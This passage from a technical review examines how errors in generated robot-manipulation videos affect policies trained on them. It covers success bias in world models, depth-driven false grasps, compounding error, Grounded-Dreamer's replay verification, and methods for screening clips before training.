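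Qwen, the automatic judge, was much stricter than people on the RoboCasa clips. It passed between 8% and 29% of them, depending on the generator, while people passed between 79% and 94%. The Pearson correlation (r), a measure from -1 to 1 of how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, was still 0.92, because both sets of scores rose together across the four generators and a correlation ignores any constant difference between them. Qwen was therefore usable for ranking those generators but would have rejected most of the clips that people accepted. Jang and colleagues added Qwen to the physics score because they found that VideoCon-Physics had not been trained on multi-camera footage or varied robot scenes.

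*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study that compares 14 generators on 50 simulated two-armed tasks, using 16 measures of video quality. The table shows three of these measures for five of the generators, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Generator | Image quality | Realism of contact, rated by an AI judge | Accuracy of the arm's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
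| Wan 2.6 (Alibaba) | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| IRASim | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| CogVideoX | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The AI judge gave Veo 3.1 the highest score of all 14 generators for realistic contact, although the arm in its footage strayed far from the recorded path. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Veo and Wan, because the action-conditioned models Ctrl-World and IRASim received the robot's commands, while a text-driven generator can lose points for a different path that would also have worked. But CogVideoX also worked from a written instruction and came close to IRASim. Its training code is public, so the team could fine-tune it on the robot, which isn't possible with a closed commercial model.

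The path measure tracks the arm but not the object, so it doesn't penalize a cup that vanishes. It also stretches or compresses the two paths in time to align them before measuring the distance, so it doesn't penalize a late grasp either. Another measure, "action following", compares clips generated from the same photograph with three different instructions and gives higher scores the more the clips differ, without checking that the differences match the instructions. The text-driven version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5 ranked first on this measure but second from last on following instructions.

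WorldArena's overall score averages 16 measures equally, only two of which concern physics. The score correlated strongly with the opinions of 70 human raters (r = 0.825), less strongly with the success of policies trained on each generator's clips (0.600), and weakly with how well a generator could plan a robot's actions (0.360). The last two correlations are rough because they come from only six generators and two tasks, but they suggest that the qualities that raise both the overall score and human ratings are only partly the ones a robot needs.

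The newer WorldArena 2.0 shows the same pattern across two simulators and a real two-armed robot. Jin and colleagues report that Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 still lead on appearance, while Ctrl-World and IRASim follow the recorded path more than three times as accurately. They also trained policies for the real robot on clips from six generators and tested them on pouring water and wiping a table. Policies trained on clips from three of the generators never succeeded at either task. Those trained on Vidar's clips did best, succeeding in 40% of attempts at pouring and none at wiping. Each success rate is based on only 10 to 20 attempts.

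### Measuring success bias

Most of these measures use actions that ought to work, so they can't reveal what a generator does with actions that shouldn't. MiraBench starts from a successful recording, keeps the opening image, and alters the commands in one of six ways:

| Change to the commands | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Halve the hand's closing commands from 40% of the way through | The object slips |
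| Open the hand almost fully while carrying | The object drops |
| Run the hand's commands ahead of the arm's | The hand lets go too early |
| Shake both arms during contact | The grasp never settles |
| Tilt the wrists by 0.8 radians, about 46° | The fingers meet the object at a bad angle |
| Lengthen the arm's approach by 30% | The hand overshoots |

Yang and colleagues define optimism bias, their name for success bias, as the share of failing actions for which the generated clip shows success. They report its complement, failure preservation, so a generator that always shows success scores 0. Some generators take motor commands. Others take text, so the researchers described each failure in words, such as the robot releasing its grip before reaching the crate. The results below give how often each generator showed the normal task completed, along with its failure preservation.

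| Generator | Input | Completes the normal task | Shows the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Commands | 14% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo 2B, fine-tuned on GR1 | Commands | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo 14B | Commands | 18% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo 14B, fine-tuned on GR1 | Commands | 92% | 12.8% |
| Wan 2.1 | Text | 58% | 87.2% |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96% | 56.4% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100% | 35.9% |

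As expected from the second cause, fine-tuning on successful recordings made both sizes of DreamDojo far better at the normal task, but it halved the smaller model's ability to show failure and left the larger model's as low as before.

The scores are imprecise because they seem to be based on only about 39 altered actions per generator. Nearly all of them are multiples of 1/39, so the fall from 48.7% to 23.1% would be a fall from 19 cases to 9. The text-driven generators also had an easier test, because their prompts described the failure they had to show.

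The judge looks at seven late frames from the normal clip and the altered one, and records optimism if the object is in the same place in both. But a generator that rarely completes the normal task can leave the object in the same place both times because nothing happened, and one that produces erratic clips can score well because of differences unrelated to the altered command. The figures for Wan 2.1 and for DreamDojo before fine-tuning are therefore hard to interpret. For generators that complete 92% of normal tasks, an object that is in the same place in both clips is almost always at the goal, so their low scores are good evidence of success bias.

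MiraBench also assumes that every altered action would fail. Xu and colleagues applied the same six kinds of change, at various strengths, to recordings from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and ran the results in the simulator. In one group of tasks, 1,196 of the 1,680 altered attempts still succeeded. Many of those changes may have been milder than MiraBench's, and the two studies used different robots. Even so, some clips that MiraBench counts as optimistic may have been right to show success.

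WorldArena provides separate evidence of the bias. Shang and colleagues ran five policies of varying skill inside Ctrl-World and Cosmos-Predict 2.5, and both generators showed higher success rates than the simulator. The team suspects that the generators had partly overfitted to successful recordings.

### Training on verified failures

Xu and colleagues also tried to correct the bias with a method called CureWM. They alter the commands of a successful demonstration from some point onwards, run the new sequence in a simulator or on a real robot, and record what happens. Then they fine-tune the existing model on the original data and the altered attempts, both failed and successful. The model's design and training objective stay the same.

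Much of the work concerned Cosmos Policy, which predicts a robot's actions, the images that will follow, and a *value*, its estimate of how likely the task is to succeed. The team defines value optimism as the share of failing actions whose value exceeds 0.5. They also measure the success–failure value gap, which is the average difference between the values of matched successful and failing actions:

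gap = average of [ V(x, a⁺) − V(x, a⁻) ]

On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, a model fine-tuned only on the standard data gave an average value of 0.605 to actions that succeed from a given situation and 0.602 to actions that fail from it. After CureWM, the averages were 0.582 and 0.300, so the gap grew from 0.003 to 0.282.

The next table compares the two models on all four task groups. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful action receives a higher value than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. False alarms are successful actions that the model rates at 0.5 or below.

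| Tasks | Model | Value optimism | Value gap | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | Standard data | 79.6% | 0.003 | 0.495 | 31.0% |
| | CureWM | 30.2% | 0.282 | 0.743 | 38.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Standard data | 64.0% | −0.011 | 0.522 | 36.3% |
| | CureWM | 47.7% | 0.081 | 0.629 | 35.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | Standard data | 53.9% | 0.004 | 0.466 | 57.4% |
| | CureWM | 37.4% | 0.086 | 0.587 | 59.4% |
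| LIBERO-10 | Standard data | 2.5% | −0.001 | 0.483 | 99.1% |
| | CureWM | 2.5% | 0.003 | 0.493 | 99.4% |

On LIBERO-Goal, optimism fell from about 80% to 30%, but false alarms on successful actions rose from 31% to 38%. The 30% is the best result from four training runs, which averaged 38%. All the altered actions used in training came from LIBERO-Goal, so the smaller gains on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object suggest that what the model learned partly transfers. Most of the failures in the LIBERO-Goal test came from demonstrations that are also in the standard training data, although the altered versions were new.

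A low rate of optimism doesn't show on its own that a model can choose good actions. On LIBERO-10, the model gave a high value to only 2.5% of failing actions, but it also gave a low value to 99% of successful ones. A model that output 0.1 for everything would have no optimism and would be useless for choosing between actions. The 0.5 threshold may be too high for LIBERO-10, because the tasks are long and training discounts the value of a success by the number of steps remaining. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, though, because an AUROC of 0.49 means the model separates success from failure no better than chance.

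Mislabelled training data can produce the same illusion. Labelling all the altered attempts as failures, including 580 that had succeeded, lowered the average value of successful actions to 0.147 and shrank the gap to 0.103. Real failures by a policy also helped less than altered demonstrations. With 140 of each and equal training, the gap was 0.014 for policy failures and 0.124 for altered demonstrations. This may be because an altered demonstration matches a successful one until the change, so the model is trained on two outcomes from nearly the same situation. However, the two sets also differed in the type and timing of their failures.

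A later test used a real Franka arm and Ctrl-World, which predicts video but no value. A prediction counted as success-like if its final image was closer to a recording of a success than to a recording of a failure. After Ctrl-World was fine-tuned on successful recordings alone, its predictions for 27 of 30 failing attempts at moving a cup were success-like. After repair with CureWM, 10 were. Three people outside the team also rated clips from half of these tests without knowing which model had made them. By majority vote, they saw success in 8 of 15 clips from before the repair and in none of the 15 from after it, while the automatic measure counted 13 and 6. The automatic measure was right about the direction of the change but overstated how often the clips showed success. Repairing the model on cups did not reliably help it with cubes.

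Better predictions did not always make a better policy. In RoboCasa, training on altered grasps for 5,000 steps gave Cosmos Policy its largest value gap, but the robot then opened a drawer in only 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28 before that training. A longer run recovered most of the lost drawer performance but erased about two thirds of the gain in the value gap. Because Cosmos Policy predicts actions and outcomes with the same network, training it to recognize failed attempts can also teach it the movements that failed. Excluding action predictions for failed attempts from the training loss raised drawer opening to 20 of 30 and returned door closing from 23 to its original 30.

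## How an error in a clip becomes an error on the robot

A policy trained by imitation learns from false clips in the same way as from true ones. Suppose a robot has to pick up a marker pen that stands upright on a table. In some of the generated clips, the fingers close just behind the pen and the pen rises with them anyway. The inverse dynamics model (IDM) turns each clip into pseudo-actions for reaching to that point, closing the fingers and lifting. After training on enough clips like these, the policy reaches slightly too far whenever a pen is in view, and the real robot's fingers miss the pen. The camera now shows a closed, empty gripper next to a pen that is still standing. No training clip contained that image, so the policy has no example to imitate.

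Policies often continue a task after a step has failed. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the term "state hallucination" for actions that would make sense only if an earlier step had worked. For example, the gripper closes without touching the object, stays closed while the arm moves to the destination, and opens with nothing in it. VLAs can do this without generated training data, but training on clips with false grasps teaches them the same sequence directly.

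### Three pixels of depth

A false grasp is hard to spot because a single camera records depth poorly. An object of width W at distance Z from a camera with focal length f, measured in pixels, appears w pixels wide:

w = f · W / Z

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels looks across a table at a gripper 8 cm wide. The gripper spans 600 × 8 / 60 = 80 pixels at 60 cm and about 77 pixels at 62 cm. A pen 1.5 cm thick stands 60 cm from the camera, and each finger pad measures 2 cm along the line of sight. At both distances, the image shows one finger on each side of the pen. When the gripper is centred at 60 cm, it grips the pen. When it is centred at 62 cm, the pads start at 61 cm and the back of the pen is at 60.75 cm, so the fingers meet 2.5 mm behind it.

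Sideways errors are much easier to see than depth errors. At this distance, one pixel sideways corresponds to 1 mm, but a one-pixel change in the gripper's width corresponds to about 7.5 mm of depth. If a network first shrinks the image to a third of its size, the 2 cm depth error changes the gripper's width by less than one pixel.

A second camera at the side, equally far away, would show the same 2 cm as a shift of 20 pixels. The second view helps only if the generator produces the same scene in both views. *Disentangled Robot Learning via Separate Forward and Inverse Dynamics Pretraining* (2026) lists mismatched views among the failures of its video predictor.

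### False clips and wrong labels

The pen grasp can fail because of an error by the generator or by the IDM. If the generator draws the gripper 77 pixels wide and the IDM correctly estimates from the clip that the hand is 62 cm from the camera, the labels match the clip, but the clip is wrong. If the generator draws the gripper in the right place and the IDM's estimate of its position is off by 2 cm, only the labels are wrong. The robot misses in both cases, but a better generator would fix only the first error, and a better IDM would fix only the second.

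To find the source of a failure, researchers hold one of the two steps fixed. RoboWM-Bench tested its IDM on real recordings, and the results suggested that the generated clips were the main problem. *PoseDiff* (2025) instead discards generated videos that show the task wrongly and measures how often the inferred actions succeed on the rest. This isolates errors in the inferred actions, provided that whoever judges the videos notices small depth errors. *Disentangled Robot Learning* sorted the failures of a system that predicts video and infers actions from it, and attributed 62% to wrong predictions and 38% to wrong actions inferred from accurate video. Mei and colleagues consider inferred actions generally too inaccurate for fine manipulation.

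The two faults can also occur together, because an IDM is less accurate on distorted frames. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriTouch* that implausible contact or deformation in a clip has this effect. In *Was the Model Given the Right Action?* (2026), an IDM estimated a mobile robot's forward motion with 0.35 m more error on generated frames than on real ones. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this came from the IDM and how much from motion that the generator had got wrong.

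Calculating labels from a known human movement also introduces errors. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) compared labels calculated from a person's reconstructed hand with labels that an IDM inferred from a generated video of a robot doing the same task. The IDM's labels appeared easier for the robot to execute, because the generated robot hand grasped the object the way a real robot hand would.

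### Random errors and consistent errors

Training on more clips can reduce the effect of random label errors, but not of systematic ones. Suppose the IDM's depth errors vary randomly from clip to clip, with a typical size of 2 cm. A policy that learns the average action from 100 similar clips would be off by about 2 / √100 = 0.2 cm. If the IDM instead places every grasp 2 cm too deep, the average stays 2 cm too deep however many clips there are. Diffusion policies learn the spread of actions as well as the average, so they would probably reproduce some of the random error too.

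*Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026), which deliberately adds noise to images to stop others from training on them, shows how much the consistency of an error matters. Random noise increased the action errors of an already trained policy by 66%, yet a new policy trained on the noisy images succeeded 73.8% of the time, against 74.2% for one trained on clean images. Noise that followed a pattern tied to the robot's actions changed the already trained policy's errors by only 3.8%, but a new policy trained on those images never succeeded. A generator that draws every cup sticking to the fingers as they close also makes a consistent error, and a test with an already trained policy could miss it.

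Random errors in an object's apparent position are harder to average away. In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, Malili (2026) trained diffusion policies on 200 human demonstrations of moving a can in a simulator, giving them the can's position as numbers instead of images. Malili added random errors to that position in the training data but left the actions correct, so the data resembled clips that show an object slightly out of place. Malili then tested the policies with exact positions.

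| Typical error in the can's position during training | Weight the policy gave to the observed position | Success with exact positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% |
| 6 mm | 0.53 | 88% |
| 9 mm | 0.35 | 76% |
| 12 mm | 0.25 | 65% |
| 18 mm | 0.14 | 38% |
| 24 mm | 0.09 | 22% |

The weight fell because the training data contained another clue. A human demonstrator steers towards the can, so the position of the arm also indicates roughly where the can is. The trained policies combined the two clues according to their reliability:

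α = V / (V + s²)

Here α is the weight on the observed position, s is the size of the added error, and V is the squared error of the estimate based on the arm. The diffusion policies behaved as if that estimate were accurate to about 7 mm, so an added error of 12 mm gave α = 49 / (49 + 144), or about 0.25. But in use the policy moves the arm itself, so the arm's position only shows where the policy has already sent it.

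Malili's policies didn't use images, and training noise had only a weak effect on the success of a simpler network without diffusion. Policies trained on generated clips also often receive zeros instead of joint readings, as in DreamGen and *RoboCurate* (2026), which may make it harder for them to rely on the arm's position.

### How small mistakes grow

After one mistake, a robot sees images that differ from its training data, and its next action is more likely to be wrong. This is called compounding error. Suppose a task takes T steps and the policy has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step while the situation is still familiar. In the worst case, it gets every later step wrong as well. A mistake at step t then spoils T − t + 1 steps, and the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

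ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1) / 2

With a 1% chance of a mistake per step and 20 steps, this comes to 2.1 spoiled steps, compared with 0.2 if each mistake affected only its own step. Doubling the task to 40 steps raises the figure about fourfold, to 8.2.

Real policies rarely do this badly, and how badly they do depends on whether they correct their own deviations. Let dₜ be the hand's distance from the correct path, let each step add a new error δ, and let L be the factor by which an existing deviation grows or shrinks:

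dₜ₊₁ = L · dₜ + δ

Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by L and adds a new error δ of 1 mm. After 20 steps, the hand is about 9 mm off course if L is 0.9, 20 mm off if L is 1, and 57 mm off if L is 1.1. Training on generated clips can increase both δ and L. Wrong pseudo-actions increase δ. Keeping L low requires examples of a robot getting back on course, which are probably rare in clips from generators trained mostly on smooth successes.

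A policy with low error on its training data can still make large errors on the robot. Malili cites a theoretical result that any smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors in use that exceed its errors on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system it controls is stable.

One remedy is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions and the robot executes several before taking a new observation. This gives the policy fewer chances to compound its mistakes by reacting to them. In *Beyond Reconstruction*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that executing four actions at a time instead of two raised success at placing cans from 2% to 80% on RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks. But executing too many means the robot moves for too long without a new observation. On three single-arm tasks with chunks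 of 64 actions, average success was 92% when the robot executed 8 or 12 actions and 54% when it executed all 64.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies another remedy, disturbing the robot during a demonstration while recording the expert's intended action. The training data then pairs off-course situations with good commands. A rough equivalent for generated video would be to start some clips from photographs of the arm slightly out of position, though those clips would still have to show a physically correct recovery.

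### Grounded-Dreamer

The most direct evidence on flawed clips comes from *Grounded-Dreamer* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a physics simulator to train the generator and to check its clips. They trained policies for seven tasks on a real Franka arm: picking up an object, pressing a button, closing a drawer, picking and placing, sweeping trash, slicing a sausage, and putting an object in a drawer.

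The process starts with one photograph of the scene and one to four photographs of the objects. Software estimates the camera's position and builds 3D models of the objects at their real size. For an object with moving parts, such as a drawer, an AI agent assembles the parts with working joints. This produces a simulated copy of the table, the robot and everything else the task involves.

An agent based on a language model then writes scripts that perform each task in the simulator, which yields 100 to 150 successful recordings per task without a human demonstration. The researchers used these recordings to fine-tune Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict2.5 and to train an IDM. They first masked everything in each frame except the arm and the objects it handled, so that the generator would learn the interaction but not the simulator's artificial-looking background. Without the masking, the generated scenes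 warped and the policies averaged 0.7% (Diffusion Policy) and 4.3% (π0.5).

To make each first frame, the simulator places the objects in random positions, and software pastes them onto a photograph of the real table. Google's image model Nano Banana 2 then makes the objects look real and varies the lighting and tablecloth. About 65% of these images were usable. Cosmos animates the usable ones, and the IDM infers the actions.

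The last step is a replay check, which runs a clip's pseudo-actions in a physics simulator to see whether they do what the clip shows. Each object's starting position is known because the simulator set it. In one published example, the clip shows the task succeeding, but in the replay the gripper is in the wrong place and the task fails. The clip looked fine because the fingers lined up with the object in the image, as in the pen example. About 45% of attempts succeeded during generation, so a team that skipped the check would probably have trained on more bad clips than good ones.

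A replay can fail because the clip is false, the labels are wrong, or the simulated copy has the wrong shape or friction, and the failure alone doesn't show which. If the copy is inaccurate, a movement could also succeed in simulation but fail on the real table.

The researchers trained each policy on 50 examples per task and tested it 20 times per task. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

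| Training data per task | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated recordings only | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| 5 real demonstrations | 8.6% | 14.3% |
| 50 verified clips | 42.9% | 55.0% |
| A few real demonstrations plus 50 verified clips | 52.9% | 65.7% |
| 50 real demonstrations | 53.6% | 63.6% |

Policies trained on the simulator's own recordings almost always failed on the real robot, even though the simulator was used to train the generator and check its output. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the realistic images that the generator added. RIGVid, a rival method in which a robot follows hand movements extracted from generated video, averaged 7.9%. On two drawer tasks, adding verified clips helped up to about 150 per task, after which the gains were small.

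### What happens when bad clips get in

The team also measured what the replay check was worth by mixing rejected clips back into the training data.

| Task | Diffusion Policy, with 100% / 80% / 50% verified clips | π0.5, with 100% / 80% / 50% verified clips |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 45 / 40 / 25 | 55 / 35 / 25 |
| Press button | 50 / 40 / 30 | 75 / 60 / 35 |
| Close drawer | 45 / 35 / 25 | 55 / 50 / 25 |
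| Pick and place | 35 / 30 / 25 | 50 / 35 / 20 |
| Sweep trash | 45 / 30 / 20 | 60 / 45 / 25 |
| Slice sausage | 55 / 45 / 20 | 60 / 50 / 30 |
| Put in drawer | 25 / 10 / 5 | 30 / 20 / 10 |
| **Average success (%)** | **42.9 / 32.9 / 21.4** | **55.0 / 42.1 / 24.3** |

Each average comes from 140 attempts. The standard error of a success rate p over n attempts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 3.5 to 4.2 points for these averages. The errors of two averages combine, so the 95% margin on a difference is about 10 to 12 points.

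| Change in verified share | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% to 80% | −10.0 ± 11.3 | −12.9 ± 11.6 |
| 80% to 50% | −11.4 ± 10.3 | −17.9 ± 10.8 |
| 100% to 50% | −21.4 ± 10.6 | −30.7 ± 10.9 |

Cutting the share of good clips from 100% to 50% lowered both policies' scores by more than the margin of error, as did cutting it from 80% to 50% for π0.5. Cutting it from 100% to 80% lowered π0.5's score by only slightly more than the margin, and Diffusion Policy's drop was within it. Combining the two policies gives a drop of 11.4 points for that cut, with a margin of about 8, so a 20% share of bad clips probably does lower the score, though the size of the effect is uncertain. These margins cover only chance variation between trials, and retraining the same policy on the same data could also change its score.

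Success fell in all 28 comparisons, at every step for every task and both policies. With only 20 attempts per entry, chance would normally produce a few increases. Every policy may have started from the same object positions, which would make the comparisons more precise than the margins of error suggest.

The test probably kept the total at 50 clips, since its results with 100% verified clips match the main results. If so, the policy trained on 80% verified clips got 10 bad clips and 10 fewer good ones. Training a policy on the 40 good clips alone would show how much of the drop in performance came from the bad clips.

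### Why flawed clips can still help

Even though half of the clips failed their replay, the policies trained on the clips did better than those trained on five real demonstrations. Diffusion Policy scored 21.4% compared with 8.6%, and π0.5 scored 24.3% compared with 14.3%. A clip in which the grasp misses by 2 cm still shows the arm approaching the right object from a sensible direction.

*Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff et al., 2026) tested this split between the overall plan and the fine movement with flawed data that didn't come from video generators. In a simulated maze, a policy trained on 50 smooth paths reached the goal 57.5% of the time. Adding 5,000 jittery paths raised this to 99.4% because they covered far more of the maze, but it also made the policy's movements about twice as jerky.

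Flaws in the plan did much more harm. In another test, the robot had to sort red and blue blocks into the correct bins, and the training data combined 50 correct demonstrations with 200 in which the bins were swapped. Compared with training on the 50 correct ones alone, the robot got better at grasping and placing, and the share of blocks it placed rose from 61.9% to 87.2%. But only 26% of those blocks were in the correct bin, so overall success fell from 61% to 22.7%.

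Their method uses flawed data only for the part of training where the data is reliable. A diffusion policy learns the overall plan from actions with a lot of added noise and the fine movement from actions with little noise. Restricting the swapped-bin demonstrations to the low-noise steps raised success to 93.3%. Generated clips with a sound plan and poor contact would need the opposite restriction, to the high-noise steps. The researchers didn't test generated clips, and their method doesn't yet deal with errors in the images.

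Generated clips also add visual variety. The Grounded-Dreamer team tested policies in out-of-distribution (OOD) scenes, with changes that included new surroundings and object arrangements.

| Training data per task | Diffusion Policy, OOD | π0.5, OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real demonstrations | 4.3% | 16.4% |
| 50 verified clips with varied scenes | 36.4% | 48.6% |

The figures are averages of the team's results for each task, though their text gives 7.1% instead of 4.3% for Diffusion Policy trained on real data. In the new scenes, the policies trained on real demonstrations scored nearly 50 points lower than in the familiar scene, while those trained on clips scored 6 or 7 points lower. Backgrounds, tablecloths and lighting varied in the clips but not in the real demonstrations. Restyling the real recordings, as GigaBrain-0 does, might have closed much of the gap, so the result is good evidence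 that visual variety helps but weaker evidence that generated movement does.

Real demonstrations can also limit the damage from flawed data. Adding a few of them to the verified clips made Grounded-Dreamer's policies about as successful as policies trained on 50 real demonstrations. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with simulated data. After training on 10 real demonstrations alone, their robot pushed a T-shaped block to a target in 2 of 20 attempts. Co-training on simulated data as well raised this to 14. Performance dropped sharply when the share of real data approached zero.

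The same study suggests how the real data helps. The best policies learned to distinguish simulated images from real ones, so they could learn different actions for each. When the simulated images matched the real ones perfectly, performance fell because the policy had no way to determine which physics applied. Labeling the source of the images improved performance. Photorealistic clips with false physics could cause the same problem, and treating them as data from a different robot, as DreamGen did with GR00T N1, may help because it also identifies their source.

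Mixing bad clips with real data doesn't make them useful, however. VeriTouch tested four policies on five real tasks that depend on contact, such as picking up an egg and pressing in a charger. The average success rate was 19.4% with real demonstrations alone, 22.9% after adding an equal number of unchecked generated clips, and 33.8% when the added clips had passed a check. Each average covers 600 attempts, so the 3.5-point gain from unchecked clips could be chance, but the further 10.9-point gain from checking them almost certainly isn't.

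### Which tasks tolerate error

No published experiment appears to have put physical errors of a known size into generated clips and then measured the policies trained on them. Grounded-Dreamer controlled how many clips were bad but not how large the errors in each clip were. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues came closer with simulated training data, moving the block's centre of mass by 3 or 6 cm and the target by up to 10 cm. Together, their experiments suggested that accurate physics may matter more than realistic images for pushing. The other useful tests disturb a robot's actions while it performs a task, without retraining its policy.

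Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Accurate End-Effector Localization for UMI-Style Robotic Manipulation Teaching*, replayed successful simulated episodes and added smooth random errors to the hand's path, but left its rotation and the gripper commands unchanged. They ran 100 attempts at each error size.

| Task | Average path error at which success fell to about half or below |
|---|---|
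| Insert a peg | 3 mm |
| Grasp and lift a cube, stack blocks, wipe a surface | 6–7 mm |
| Rearrange objects on a table | 10 mm |
| Toss an object | 19 mm |

The 2 cm error in the pen example is larger than any of these. An error of one pixel in the gripper's apparent width, about 7.5 mm, makes cube grasps fail about half the time. The comparison is rough because these errors varied around the correct path, while a consistent depth error would shift every grasp in the same direction.

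Chen and colleagues added random errors to the commands of trained policies and also found large differences between tasks. With small errors, success stayed close to normal on all three single-arm tasks. With errors about four times larger, the robot still lifted a cube in 64.3% of attempts, but it moved a can in only 17.3% and fitted a square nut over a peg in 2.7%. Rotation errors did more harm than position errors of comparable size on the command scale. The researchers concluded that no single error threshold applies to every task, so one can't judge from an IDM's average error alone whether its labels are good enough.

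Tasks tolerate more error when the target is large, as in pressing a button or closing a drawer, or when the robot can keep correcting itself, as in pushing. Narrow fits leave little room for correction, and long tasks offer more chances for a mistake that spoils the rest. In Grounded-Dreamer, putting an object in a drawer had the longest clips and the lowest success with every kind of training data that worked at all. When 20% of the clips were bad, Diffusion Policy's success on this task fell from 5 attempts in 20 to 2. Twenty attempts are too few to measure the loss precisely, but the drop is consistent with errors accumulating over a long task.

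## Screening generated data before training

A policy probably does worse if a fifth of its training clips are bad, so many pipelines now discard some clips before training. DreamGen measured the quality of its clips mainly by the success of the policies trained on them, but Gao and colleagues point out that this doesn't validate any individual clip. Validating a clip means checking the video, the pseudo-actions inferred from it, or whether the two agree. The table lists the main checks, roughly from easiest to run to strictest.

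| Check | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vision-language model judges the clip | A few frames | Vanishing objects, distorted arms, the wrong task | Small depth errors, wrong action labels |
| Speed and acceleration limits | The pseudo-actions | Jumps and jitter | Smooth movements to the wrong place |
| Comparison of the clip with the replayed motion | A simulated robot | Labels that don't match the clip | Missed grasps, slipping, the object's fate |
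| Replay for task success | A simulated robot and objects | Most movements that would fail | Errors in the simulated copy |
| Touch checks | A generator that also predicts touch | Contact at the wrong moment or with the wrong force | False contact that appears in both video and touch |
| Human review | Someone's time | Incoherent scenes, unclear outcomes | Errors of a few millimetres |

### Asking a vision-language model

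A vision-language model can screen a clip before anyone infers its actions. In *RoboCurate*, a screening method for generated robot data, Gemini 2.5 Flash receives eight frames and scores from 1 to 5 how plausibly the robot's arm and hand move in depth. *RoboCurate* discards clips that score below 3. Another model checks whether each clip follows its instruction and, if it doesn't, writes a new instruction to match, so a clip of a robot picking up the wrong cup can still be used as a demonstration of picking up that cup.

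Models used to judge generated videos make many mistakes. For VeriTouch, Wang and colleagues had people mark 100 generated videos on seven criteria, such as whether objects persist and whether solid things pass through each other. The published precision and recall imply that people found violations in half of the 700 judgments and that GPT-6 Astra missed about 65% of them. The team also fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 951 labelled examples. It missed only 33% of the violations, but it flagged violations in 18% of the cases where people had found none, compared with 4% for GPT-6 Astra.

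Judges can also be too strict. *RoboGaze* (2026) reports that standard VLMs recognised only 17% of faultless clips as faultless. Its own system, which divides the work among several specialised VLM agents and adds a critic to verify their findings, recognised 85%. Among the generated demonstrations the system selected, 80% were good, compared with 71% for the alternative. Since a judge can err in either direction, a team should test its judge on clips the team has labelled before choosing a threshold.

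Giving a judge measurements as well as frames can improve it. RoboProbe, from Yang and colleagues, extracts evidence by segmenting objects, tracking them and estimating 3D geometry, then asks a VLM targeted questions about contact, persistence, solidity and deformation. It ranked five generators in the same order as human annotators. That is enough for choosing a generator, but a method can rank generators correctly and still misjudge many individual clips.

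A plausibility score also does not show whether the robot did the task. *RoboJudge* (2026), a benchmark of 800 human-rated clips for testing automatic judges, scores the two separately because a clip of the wrong action can be physically faultless. Plausibility may be a poor guide to whether a robot can execute the movement. *Dream.exe* (2026) compares a range of generators and finds a correlation of −0.03 between scores for physical plausibility and success at executing the movements. LTX 2.3 came first for plausibility and last on one of the success measures. Four human raters gave versions of Cosmos Policy high marks for plausibility but low marks for following the task. These comparisons are between generators, so plausibility might still help to sort clips from a single generator.

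### Checking speed and acceleration

Once an inverse dynamics model (IDM) has labelled a clip, a few lines of arithmetic can test whether the robot could follow the labels. If qₜ is a joint's angle at step t and Δt is the time between steps, then

speed: vₜ = (qₜ₊₁ − qₜ) / Δt

acceleration: αₜ = (vₜ₊₁ − vₜ) / Δt

jerk: jₜ = (αₜ₊₁ − αₜ) / Δt

Suppose the robot receives 20 commands a second and the labels for one joint are 0.50, 0.52, 0.70 and 0.72 radians. The joint would have to turn at 0.4, then 3.6, then 0.4 radians per second. If its limit is 2 radians per second, the robot can't follow these labels. The acceleration also swings from +64 to −64 radians per second squared, which usually means that the arm jumped between two frames of the clip.

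In *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards*, which introduced EVA, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that clips without visible faults and movements that succeeded generally scored better on measures of how smooth the action labels are. But an arm that barely moves or moves smoothly to the wrong place also scores well. Smoothing the labels around abrupt changes didn't help in a test on three simulated tasks, where the success rate was 51.7% with smoothing and 53.0% without it. An abrupt change seems to be a sign that the clip has gone wrong, and smoothing the labels leaves the wrong movement in place.

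*RynnWorld-Latent* (2026) screens generated data using limits on joint position and smoothness, along with checks on visual quality and on how plausibly the robot interacts with objects. The actions come from retargeting a source motion to the robot, while a separate generator produces the video. The researchers caution that aligning the actions and video in time doesn't make them physically consistent.

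### Comparing a clip with its replay

*RoboCurate* checks a generated clip's pseudo-actions by turning them back into a video that a program can compare with the clip. A simulated copy of the robot performs the actions with no objects in the scene, while a camera on its head films them. If the arm moves differently in the two videos, the pseudo-actions are wrong and the clip is discarded.

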